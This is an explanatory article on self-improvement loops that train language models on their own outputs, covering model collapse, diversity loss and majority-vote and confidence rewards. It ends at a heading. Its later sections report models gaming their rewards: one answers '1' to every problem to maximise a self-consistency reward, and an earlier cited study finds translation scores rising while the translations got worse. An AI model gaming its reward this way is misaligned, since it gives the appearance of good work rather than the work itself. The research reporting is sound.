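# Premature convergence and performance ceilings when language models train on their own outputs

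## The self-improvement loop and what can go wrong with it

A self-improvement loop trains a language model on text it has written. In each round, the model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and a training step moves the model towards the outputs that scored well. The updated model then writes the next batch. Developers like the method because good human-written solutions are expensive, and few people can write them for hard enough problems. In one version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the procedure scores outputs by checking them against a known answer or running a program test. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR as central to recent gains in reasoning.

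Many self-improvement loops gain quickly for a few rounds and then stop improving. In others, the average score keeps rising while the outputs grow more alike, and some loops get worse. Whether and how soon these problems appear depends a good deal on what scores the outputs.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-improvement loop only as one that runs without continuous human correction and in which each round builds on the last. The word "self" is slightly misleading, because a loop with an outside verifier, such as a proof checker or a second model, still counts.

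### Generate, score, update

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 16 outputs per question. When a model answers a single maths problem 16 times, the answers differ because a language model is a probability distribution. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it generates text by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model, seen as a distribution over outputs for each prompt, a policy.

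Suppose eight of the 16 answers give the same wrong number, three give other wrong numbers, and five give the right one. Four of those five use algebra and one uses a geometric argument.

The next step is the verifier, which is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output. If the problem has an answer key, comparing final numbers gives five acceptances and eleven rejections. The update then raises the probability of the accepted answers, most simply by fine-tuning the model on them as if a person had written them. One round consists of doing this for a few thousand problems.

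Each step can fail on its own. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists what a round needs: outputs that differ in quality, scores that track quality, and an update that makes the model reproduce the better mixture of outputs. If all 16 answers are equally wrong, even a perfect verifier has no better answer to select. For example, GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so 16 equal scores give no signal for improving the model.

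The method goes back to three papers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a six-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, and retrained the model on it, repeating the process until accuracy levelled off. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop to machine translation, using a learned scorer and keeping only outputs that scored above a rising threshold. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) let the model grade its own answers.

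### The update as a reweighting

Write pₜ(y | x) for the probability that the model after t rounds gives output y to prompt x, and s for the score of that output. Song and colleagues write the target of the next update as

pₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ pₜ(y | x) · w(s)

where w turns a score into a weight of zero or more, and ∝ stands for rescaling the products so that they sum to one.

Accept-or-reject filtering is the crudest choice of w, setting it to 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the 16 samples are treated as the model's exact distribution, algebra starts with 4/16 of the probability and geometry with 1/16. After filtering, algebra has 4/5, geometry has 1/5 and the wrong answers have zero, so the ratio between the two correct routes is still four to one. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) derive the same rule from expectation-maximisation, an older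 statistical method that alternates between estimating a better distribution and fitting a model to it.

A gentler choice comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the current model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution q lies from another, p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

The divergence KL(q ‖ pₜ) is zero when q and pₜ are identical, and it grows as q puts weight where pₜ put little. The training objective is to maximize the average score under q minus β · KL(q ‖ pₜ), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging gives a constant minus β · KL(q ‖ p\*), with p\* ∝ pₜ · exp(s/β). A KL divergence is never negative, so the best q is p\*. The weight is therefore w(s) = exp(s/β).

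With scores of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the chance of a correct answer in the running example rises from 31% to 55%. A second round, with the penalty now measured from the updated model, raises it to 77%, the same as a single round at β = 0.5. So the penalty slows the loop, but it doesn't limit how far the model can drift unless developers measure the penalty from a fixed starting point.

Selection multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, so it can't help an answer that the model never produces. This limits nearly every loop. Zelikman and colleagues ran into it early on. Their loop stopped solving new problems because failed problems gave no training signal, so they showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

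But the formula describes a target that a real network only approximates. Training on one problem changes behaviour on others, so a model could in principle learn to solve problems for which it had never sampled a correct answer. Song and colleagues allow for this, but in their experiments the only gain beyond the target came from models learning the required answer format.

### Measuring the spread of outputs

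Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same output, and largest if all outputs are equally likely. In the running example, with answers grouped into four kinds (algebra, geometry, the popular wrong number, other wrong numbers), filtering lowers the entropy from 1.18 to 0.50, using natural logarithms. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the old one is 1.16. For an exact filter, this divergence is always the logarithm of one over the acceptance rate, here log(16/5), so a stricter filter produces a larger divergence. A real model has too many possible outputs to list, so researchers commonly average the entropy of its next-token probabilities instead.

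Falling entropy is not necessarily a bad sign. Here it fell because the wrong answers disappeared. It is more informative to measure pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Now imagine a test with two problems, before and after some rounds of training:

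| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 before | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| pass@1 after | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| pass@8 before | 99.6% | 57% | 78% |
| pass@8 after | almost 100% | 0% | 50% |

On any single problem the two measures move in the same direction, so when the averages move in opposite directions, as they do here, some problems must have got worse while others improved. A user who asks once is better off, but one who can try eight times and recognise the right answer is worse off. The loop also loses training data, because problem B no longer yields any accepted answers.

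### Plateau, diversity collapse, decline and model collapse

People use "collapse" for several different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

A plateau is the mildest failure. The score stops rising, and the level it reaches is the loop's performance ceiling. This ceiling is specific to the loop, so a better verifier or fresh problems may raise it. Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models on maths and coding problems with a correctness check and saw diminishing gains after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting to a small set of problems. When Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models check their own work on school maths, the generation–verification gap (the gain available from reweighting) shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds.

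Diversity collapse is a loss of variety, and it can happen even as a model's score rises. In the same experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@k rose with each round for small k and fell for large k, as in the table above. Looping doesn't always cause diversity collapse. Singh and colleagues used correct rewards and few rounds, and found that pass@k improved along with their other measures.

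The average score itself can peak and then decline. He et al. found this pattern in every method they tested that rewards a model using only its own confidence or the agreement among its answers. It can also happen with a trustworthy reward. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an experiment by Lin in which the reward came from a real check, yet pass@1 on coding tasks climbed and then fell, sometimes to near zero.

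Model collapse usually means the loss of quality and rare content when models train repeatedly on earlier models' outputs. It differs from diversity collapse under selection mainly because the classic case has no filter. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. Some concern rising error on real data, others a distorted or narrowed distribution, and one a change in how much additional data helps. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same figure as evidence against collapse because they counted only error that grows without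 bound.

The term "premature convergence" comes from earlier work on evolutionary search. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the fitter ones and recombines them into the next generation. The population has converged prematurely when its members are so alike that recombining them yields nothing better than the parents, although better solutions exist. *Degree of population diversity* (1997) proves that in genetic algorithms without mutation, the random changes that bring in new variants, the population's diversity goes to zero with probability one.

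The parallel with language models is fairly close. In the running example, each sample has a 1 in 16 chance of using the geometric argument, so about 36% of batches of 16 don't contain it. The filter then has no copy to keep, and training on algebra alone may make the argument rarer still. The parallel isn't exact, because a language model seldom gives an output a probability of exactly zero, and what it learns on other problems may bring the lost argument back. Still, "premature convergence" is more specific than "plateau", which also covers a model that has levelled off because it has solved every problem in its training set.

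### Where the score comes from

Chen and colleagues rank the possible signals by how far a loop can trust them. Splitting their category of judges according to whether the judge is the same model gives five kinds, from strong to weak:

1. A proof checker. If the model writes its solution in a formal language, the checker accepts only valid derivations. What can still go wrong is the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem.
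2. Program tests, and answer keys along with them. These are reliable as far as they go, but code can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be faulty, and a right number can follow from wrong reasoning.
3. An outside judge, such as a second model or a scorer trained on human preferences. Its competence limits the loop, and training can exploit its weaknesses. Gulcehre and colleagues saw a standard reinforcement learning method do this quickly with two automatic translation metrics, so that scores went up while translations could get worse.
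4. The model's own judgement, where the same model grades its answers on request. Yuan and colleagues ran three iterations of this kind on Llama 2 70B, the first trained on human-written seed data, and the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10% to 20%. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. A grader that shares the writer's weights is likely to share its mistakes.
5. The model's own confidence, read off its token probabilities or off the agreement among its answers.

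In the running example, an answer key accepts the five correct answers out of 16, while a majority vote accepts the eight identical wrong ones. The reweighting formula works the same way whichever answers are accepted, so under the majority vote it drives the probability of the correct answer towards zero.

People still use the weak signals because those are available for every kind of output. A model has some confidence in a legal memo or a short story, for example, but no proof checker can verify either. Chen and colleagues observe that the loops with the strongest demonstrated gains are near the top of the ranking, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

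Training signals can also be divided into intrinsic and external, and this division does not follow the ranking. An intrinsic reward is a score computed only from the model's own outputs or confidence. An external signal carries information that the model's current distribution did not produce, such as the result of running a program, a human label or a passage of real text. He et al. argue that all intrinsic rewards end up sharpening the model, which means moving probability towards outputs that were already likely. This helps when those outputs are right and does damage when they are wrong.

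The model's own judgement is hard to classify as intrinsic or external. He et al. class self-verification as external because checking an answer can be much easier computationally than finding one, and in their tests it kept improving where purely intrinsic rewards broke down. That argument is reasonable for tasks where checking is much easier. But if the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict, and nothing gets executed or looked up, no new information enters the loop, so it seems safer to count the verdict as intrinsic.

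## Training on unfiltered model outputs

In the simplest self-improvement loop, the model generates a batch of text, trains on all of it without a verifier, and then generates the next batch. Every output gets the same weight in the reweighting formula, so each update targets the model's existing distribution. Developers can create this loop by accident when they collect web pages that earlier models generated, though few would build it to improve a model. It is also the natural baseline for loops that select their outputs.

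### Why exact imitation changes nothing

Language models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y) over the training texts y, where q(y) is the probability the model gives to y. If the texts come from the model's own distribution p, the loss of a successor q splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Training can't change H(p), the entropy of the old model. The divergence is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is at its minimum before training begins. The gradient averaged over the model's own outputs is also zero, since Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0. The model in the running example, which gets 31% of its answers right, would still get 31% right after training.

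Zenil (2026) concludes in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving* that a model does not improve just by matching its own distribution. A separate criterion has to establish that a change is an improvement.

In practice, training on unfiltered outputs changes the model because a finite batch never exactly matches the distribution it was sampled from. The gradient averages to zero over all possible batches, but it is usually nonzero for the batch the model trains on.

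### How finite samples lose variety

Take a model with a fixed list of possible outputs, where output i has probability qᵢ. In each round it draws N outputs independently, then sets each new probability to that output's share of the sample. Define diversity as the chance that two independent draws differ:

D = 1 − Σ qᵢ²

An output's share of the sample has mean qᵢ and variance qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/N. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. Writing q′ and D′ for the values after the round and summing over all outputs gives

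E[Σ q′ᵢ²] = Σ qᵢ² + (1/N) Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) = Σ qᵢ² + D/N

and therefore

E[D′] = (1 − 1/N) D

After t rounds, the expected diversity is (1 − 1/N)ᵗ times its starting value. After 50 rounds, about 61% is left with N = 100 and about 95% with N = 1,000.

Training on unfiltered outputs favours neither good outputs nor bad ones. Each output's expected share stays the same from round to round, but its actual share fluctuates, and an output whose share hits zero can't return. If the loop runs long enough, one output ends up with all the probability. Each output's chance of being that one equals its starting probability. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift.

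D understates the loss of rare outputs because common ones dominate it. With N = 1,000, an output with an initial probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first sample. By round 50, the chance that it has disappeared is about 96%, although D is still at 95%.

The formula describes neutral resampling (repeated copying without selection), not neural training in general. A neural network rarely assigns an output zero probability, which slows the loss of diversity, but it may also fit the sample poorly and add its own errors.

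### Collapse in a small language model

The founding experiment on model collapse included both kinds of error. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then generated a continuation for every 64-token block of the collection. The next model trained on those continuations and generated its own, and so on for nine generations.

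The researchers measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, so a value of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M began at 115 and reached 34 after training on the real articles. Later generations trained without any original data did worse, by what the paper describes as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which most likely means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set, performance got only slightly worse.

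Later generations produced more text to which the original model gave high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Neutral resampling explains the narrowing but not text like this, because it can only lose outputs, not create new ones. Shumailov and colleagues trace errors of this kind to the limits of the network and the training procedure. Each generation then learns its predecessor's errors as if they were facts about the language.

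The models generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling at random, so some of the narrowing may come from the generation method. When the researchers penalised repetition to test whether repeated phrases were to blame, perplexity doubled compared with the original. The paper proves that collapse is certain for idealised models that train for unlimited generations with no real data after the start. The experiment ran for nine rounds with one small model, which is too little to establish that result.

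### Replacing old data or adding to it

New text on the web mostly adds to old text rather than replacing it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. In every round, they sampled a new dataset as large as the original. One series of models trained only on the newest dataset, while another trained on the original plus everything generated since.

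Replacing the original data with model outputs raised the error on held-out stories at every model size and sampling temperature. Adding the outputs to the original data kept the error level or lowered it. Because this also gave the models more data, the researchers trained a third series on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so more data helps but doesn't substitute for keeping the original data.

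A simple model that only estimates an average shows why replacing old data and accumulating it have different effects. Suppose the average of each new batch misses its target by a random error with variance v. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds v to the variance of the estimate, or v/n if the synthetic batches are n times as large. If the batches accumulate instead, the newest of n equal batches is 1/n of the data, so it shifts the estimate by 1/n of its error and adds v/n² to the variance.

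| Training data in round n | Variance added | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | v | 10v | 100v | none |
| Synthetic only, n times as much | v/n | 2.9v | 5.2v | none |
| Original data and all later batches | v/n² | 1.55v | 1.63v | 1.64v |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same pattern for linear regression, building on Dohmatob and colleagues' earlier analysis of the replacement case. Diversity, D, behaves similarly. Under accumulation, round n of neutral resampling multiplies D by 1 − 1/(n²N), so with N = 100, more than 98% of the diversity remains after any number of rounds.

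Accumulation limits the damage, but on average the estimate never gets better than v, which is what one round on real data gives. Accumulation also takes more compute each round, because round ten uses ten times as much data as round one. It worked less well for some image generators. In variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

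### How much real data a loop needs

Under accumulation, the original data makes up half the training set in round two, a third in round three, and eventually almost none of it. Between versions of the same paper, Zenil changed position on whether a vanishing share can be enough.

In the first version, the model trains each round on a mixture of data in which a share α is real. The paper presents a proof that the model degenerates as α goes to zero, and concludes that fully autonomous self-training can't sustain growth. The later version withdraws the requirement that α stay above a fixed floor because it was too strong, and describes its thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem.

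The correction is easy to check. Let P be the real distribution and Qₜ the model after t rounds. If the model learns each mixture perfectly, then

Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − αₜ)(Qₜ − P)

so each round multiplies the gap by 1 − αₜ. If the real share runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, and it closes completely in the limit. If the share runs 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, half the gap remains forever. The share vanishes in both cases. As long as every share is below one, the gap closes exactly when the shares add up to infinity.

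However, this calculation leaves out sampling noise, and part of the original worry returns when it is included. If each round also adds a random error of variance v to the model's average, and the share of real data falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the variance still grows without limit, at about a third of the rate it would with no real data. The batches would also have to grow to keep the variance bounded. A constant real share of 10% holds the variance to about 5.3v, which fits the mild decline that Shumailov and colleagues saw in their 10% runs.

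The later version keeps several of the first version's claims. Exact imitation gives a model no direction in which to improve, and finite resampling loses variety on average. A closed loop also can't gain information about the outside world, because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data never adds information about its source. But the later version notes that a finite learner hasn't extracted everything its data contain, so it may still get better at using what it has. It drops the general inference that models collapse as the share of real data approaches zero. Both versions exempt loops with an independent check, such as a proof checker.

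Later work has mostly tried to find how much real data is enough, or to keep synthetic data out. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe a proof that training remains stable if the share of real data is high enough, and methods that use watermarks to find and remove synthetic text. They also write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that recovery afterwards is nearly impossible. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the accumulation experiments unless "collapse" means any rise in error. The second seems too strong outside a closed loop, since fresh real data keeps closing the gap in the idealised mixture above.

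### Several models instead of one

Other models are another possible source of correction. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) repeated the Wikipedia experiment with groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 models. All began as copies of one pretrained model, either OPT-125M or the smallest GPT-2. Each trained on its own slice of the articles, and every group had the same total amount of data. After each round, Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the group's output, then divided it equally among its models.

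A single model did best at first because it trained on all the real data rather than a share of it, but its perplexity then rose quickly. The groups of 16 started with poor scores and improved over time. Groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds in both model families. The best group size also grew with the number of rounds. With a larger OPT model of 350 million parameters, the single model collapsed more severely, and the best group size over ten rounds rose to 16.

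Hodel and West attribute this to how useful the data is to the model that receives it. A model's own output closely resembles what it has already learned, while another model's output may contain something it lacks. But the design also changes how much text each model trains on. In a group of 16, each model sees a sixteenth of the text, which hurts while the text is real and helps once it has degraded. They accept that both effects contribute, and their follow-up tests suggest that dataset size alone doesn't explain the result.

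Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real articles in every round helped the single model most and the large groups least, and it barely changed the best group size. The groups recovered information that was spread across their models from the start, so the remedy depends on the models containing different information. Sixteen models with the same training data and the same gaps would gain much less from training on one another's outputs.

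### Uneven changes in the language

Perplexity reduces a model's whole use of language to one number. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, instead counted 17 features of the text. Each of the five models studied, which had 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, went through ten rounds of training on 3,000 of its own texts, with no human text mixed in.

In GPT-2, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency. Hedging words rose by 44% and em-dashes by 29%. Over the same rounds, question marks fell by 92%, passive constructions by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. But sentences had deeper grammatical trees and a 100-word stretch contained more distinct words, so someone monitoring the loop with these two standard measures of complexity would have concluded that the writing was getting richer.

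Liu proposes that a feature declines faster the more nested grammatical relations it requires. For example, "however" requires none, while a question requires rearranging a clause. Across all five models, the depth of nesting had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the rate of decline, compared with 0.23 for the feature's initial rarity. A control model trained on human text showed no such pattern.

The uneven change is better supported than the explanation for it. In GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was not statistically significant. Exclamation marks require no grammatical structure, so under that explanation they should have multiplied, but they almost vanished. Question marks rose by 44% in one of the other models. Some of the depth scores are also debatable, since irregular past tenses ("went") count as deeper than regular ones ("walked"). Liu reports that the overall correlation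 still holds when the irregular verbs are moved down a level.

### Larger models and a billion tokens per round

Small models take little compute to run through many generations, but their failures might come from being weak to begin with. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training data is public. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens, starting from either an empty prompt or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document, and continued its pretraining on the generated text. The study then measured perplexity on the original training data and the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

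| Model | Real tokens in prompt | Average score, start → round 3 | Perplexity, start → round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 → 58.6 | 11.04 → 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 → 58.4 | 11.04 → 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 → 59.0 | 11.04 → 12.01 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 → 63.1 | 9.61 → 10.07 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.12 |

The declines are small, but they occurred in all six settings. One intermediate exception was the 13B model with an empty prompt, whose perplexity fell to 9.32 after the first round even as its average score dropped. In the paper's control experiment, the same comparison shows a slight rise, from 10.50 to 10.60, so the exception may come from how the researchers measured perplexity.

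As a control, Nakamura and colleagues ran the same training on a billion tokens of real text. The 7B model improved on every test, so the training settings were not at fault at that size. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3, with gains on some tests and losses on others, so the control is less convincing for that model.

These declines seem more likely to come from lower text quality than from loss of variety. When GPT-4o compared generated texts with real ones, it preferred the real text in 86% of cases after one round of the 7B model with an empty prompt, and in 98% after three. A billion tokens is such a large sample that neutral resampling would lose almost no variety in three rounds, and the researchers found no consistent link between the diversity of the generated text and the test scores. However, they measured diversity by the average similarity between texts, which could miss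 the kind of uneven change that Liu found.

Filtering the text by perplexity didn't help either. The researchers had the 7B model write three times as much text as needed, split it into thirds by the model's own perplexity scores, and trained a model on each third. None of the three trained models beat the starting model's average score.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that published successes owe their gains to outside knowledge that people built into the pipelines through prompts, task selection and filters. Their experiments directly support the first conclusion, at least for these models and three rounds. The second is an inference, since they didn't build a successful pipeline and remove its parts to see which mattered. It fits the loop that Zelikman and colleagues built, which depended on people for the problems and the answer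 key.

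## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Many problems have no answer key. A model can produce a substitute by answering each problem many times and treating its most common answer as correct. Other methods instead reward the model for being confident. Neither kind of reward needs human labels, and both favor some outputs over others, which training on unfiltered outputs does not do.

### Majority vote as the answer key

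Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built a loop that repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of problems and have the current model write n answers to each. They used 16 problems and 32 answers.
2. Extract the final result from each answer and take the most common one as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
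4. Make one reinforcement learning update, then start again with the updated model.

The vote adds almost no compute, because reinforcement learning already generates a group of answers per problem. It gives a useful signal at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single sample, which is one form of the generation–verification gap. Earlier methods usually took the vote once or a few times and fine-tuned on the result, whereas in this loop the labels change along with the model.

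Suppose a problem has three possible results. The model gives A, which is wrong, 50% of the time, B, which is right, 30% of the time, and C, which is wrong, 20% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the reweighting formula multiplies the probability of the majority answer by e, about 2.72, and rescales. If the model takes enough samples for A to win every vote, the probabilities change like this:

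| Round | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 94% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 11% | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 5% | 45% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 21% |

If the probabilities of A and B are swapped, the right answer starts at 50%, and the same three rounds raise pass@1 to 95% and pass@8 from 99.6% to almost 100%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of problem, average pass@1 rises from 40% to 49% while pass@8 falls from 97% to 60%. With more rounds, both measures approach 50%, the share of problems on which the starting model's majority vote was right. So if training on one problem doesn't affect the others, the accuracy of that vote is the performance ceiling.

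With few samples, luck matters too. In the original example, B is the sole winner of an eight-sample vote about 16% of the time. If that happens in the first round, B jumps to 54% and A drops to 33%, and B is the favourite from then on. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models this kind of training as a race between the leading answers and predicts, before training starts, which questions are still open. For a problem with only two answers, *Co-RL* (2026) gives a proof that the probability p of the right one changes at the rate

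ηp(1 − p)G(p)

where η is the step size and G has the same sign as p − ½. The right answer therefore gains ground above one half and loses it below. One half itself is an unstable balance point.

### Confidence as the reward

Voting requires results that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and conversations. Confidence rewards use the model's next-token probabilities instead. He and colleagues compare several, including self-certainty and negative entropy. For an output y of |y| tokens, these are

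self-certainty(y) = (1/|y|) Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

negative entropy(y) = −(1/|y|) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model's distribution over the next token at position i, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the vocabulary had only two tokens and the model split its probability evenly between them, self-certainty would be 0 and negative entropy −0.69. At 90% and 10%, they rise to 0.51 and −0.33. Other versions reward the average log-probability of the tokens in the output, or the probability of the output as a whole.

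The correct answer doesn't appear in any of these formulas. To see what they do to the model, take the log-probability of the whole output under the starting model as the reward, with a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy is then proportional to

p · exp(log p / β) = p^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each is treated as a single output, their probabilities become about 66%, 24% and 11%. Squaring preserves the ranking and raises the probability of the most likely answer.

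The general argument for sharpening in He et al. relies on more probable outputs earning more reward, as they do here. It doesn't cover self-certainty, because self-certainty measures distance from a uniform distribution, so an unlikely output can score well. He et al. still expect self-certainty to sharpen the model, since it favours peaked distributions.

### What sharpening can extract

Sharpening can't add information to a model, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it has a computational benefit. Calculating the probability that a model assigns to a complete response is easy, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently. Picking the most likely token at every step can miss it. Sharpening does this search during training so the model can later produce the response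 in one attempt.

Under their formal definition, a model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it assigns probability at least 1 − δ to the starting model's most probable response. A probability above one half is enough for most purposes, because picking the most likely token at every step is then guaranteed to produce that response.

The cost depends on what they call coverage:

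C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y\* | x)

Here y\* is the starting model's most probable response to prompt x, and 1/p is the average number of samples needed to draw it once. C is therefore 4 if the response has a probability of a quarter on every prompt, and a million if it has a probability of one in a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C. Sampling many responses, keeping the most probable and fine-tuning on it comes close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid the dependence on C, but the proof needs extra assumptions about the model's structure.

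Good coverage means that the model often produces the response it rates highest, whether or not that response is right. Experiments are needed to show if such responses tend to be right.

Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest probability. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task tested. It didn't always beat picking the most likely token at every step, and in some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. Some of the models were too weak for their probabilities to be a good guide to correctness. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on school maths, the method selected short responses that left out useful reasoning. Majority voting generally gave larger gains than selecting by probability.

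They then trained two small models on the selected responses. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% in relative terms on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 2% on easier school problems. Mistral-7B gained about 9% on MATH, with a large margin of error. These figures come from the best checkpoint in a single round of training, so they show that sharpening can help but not whether further rounds can keep improving accuracy.

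### A convergence theorem and what it predicts

He and colleagues prove that if a majority-vote loop continues, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 and every other answer disappears. The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same in every round and that every update raises its probability. Among the outputs that reach the majority answer, the relative frequencies stay as they were in the starting model, so in this idealised setting different routes to the same answer all survive.

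The argument follows the probability u left over for all other answers. A complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), so once u is small, each round shrinks it by the same factor. If a real update covers only a fraction η of the distance to the optimum, then

new u ≈ u · (1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)))

The proof needs η to stay above some fixed minimum, which is slightly stronger than the stated assumption. Without that minimum, the probability could keep rising in ever smaller steps and level off below 1.

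To check the assumptions, the researchers trained a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer's probability started between 7% and 15% and rose to at least 98.5% within 50 steps, and the majority answer never changed. In ordinary training, which uses about eight samples and thousands of problems at once, the assumption that the majority answer stays the same is much less certain.

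If the assumption held on every problem, the loop would level off at the accuracy of the starting model's vote. But in experiments, some loops have finished well above that accuracy and others have fallen almost to zero.

### Near parity, then one answer to everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 17,398 generally harder ones from a collection called DAPO, and 919 from past papers of AIME, an American competition. They tested it on newer competition problems and compared it with the same model trained on true answers.

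At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the starting accuracy with all three training sets. With MATH and AIME, it matched training on true answers. With DAPO, it matched training on true answers at first, but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then declined. The model trained on MATH also collapsed when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

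After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, the model responded to almost any problem with a few unrelated tokens followed by the final answer "1". Its self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the starting model had both risen sharply just as test accuracy collapsed. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, but it stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on AIME.

Answering "1" every time is an optimal strategy under this reward. With many samples, the average reward on a problem equals the probability of the model's most common answer, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer to that problem. A model that ignores the problem and writes "1" therefore earns as much as one that solves all 17,398 problems, and it has to learn only one response instead of a different answer for each problem.

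The template can also spread from problem to problem. Suppose the leading answer to a hard problem has a probability of 10% and "1" has 8%. If updates from other problems multiply the weight of "1" by 1.5, its probability rises to about 11.5% and it wins the vote, so training on this problem also reinforces "1". On an easy problem where the leading answer has 70% and "1" has 2%, the weight of "1" would have to grow more than 35-fold to win. This difference fits the finding that the loop collapsed sooner on harder data. The spread also violates the convergence theorem's first assumption, because the majority answer changes during training.

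### Attempts to tune the decline away

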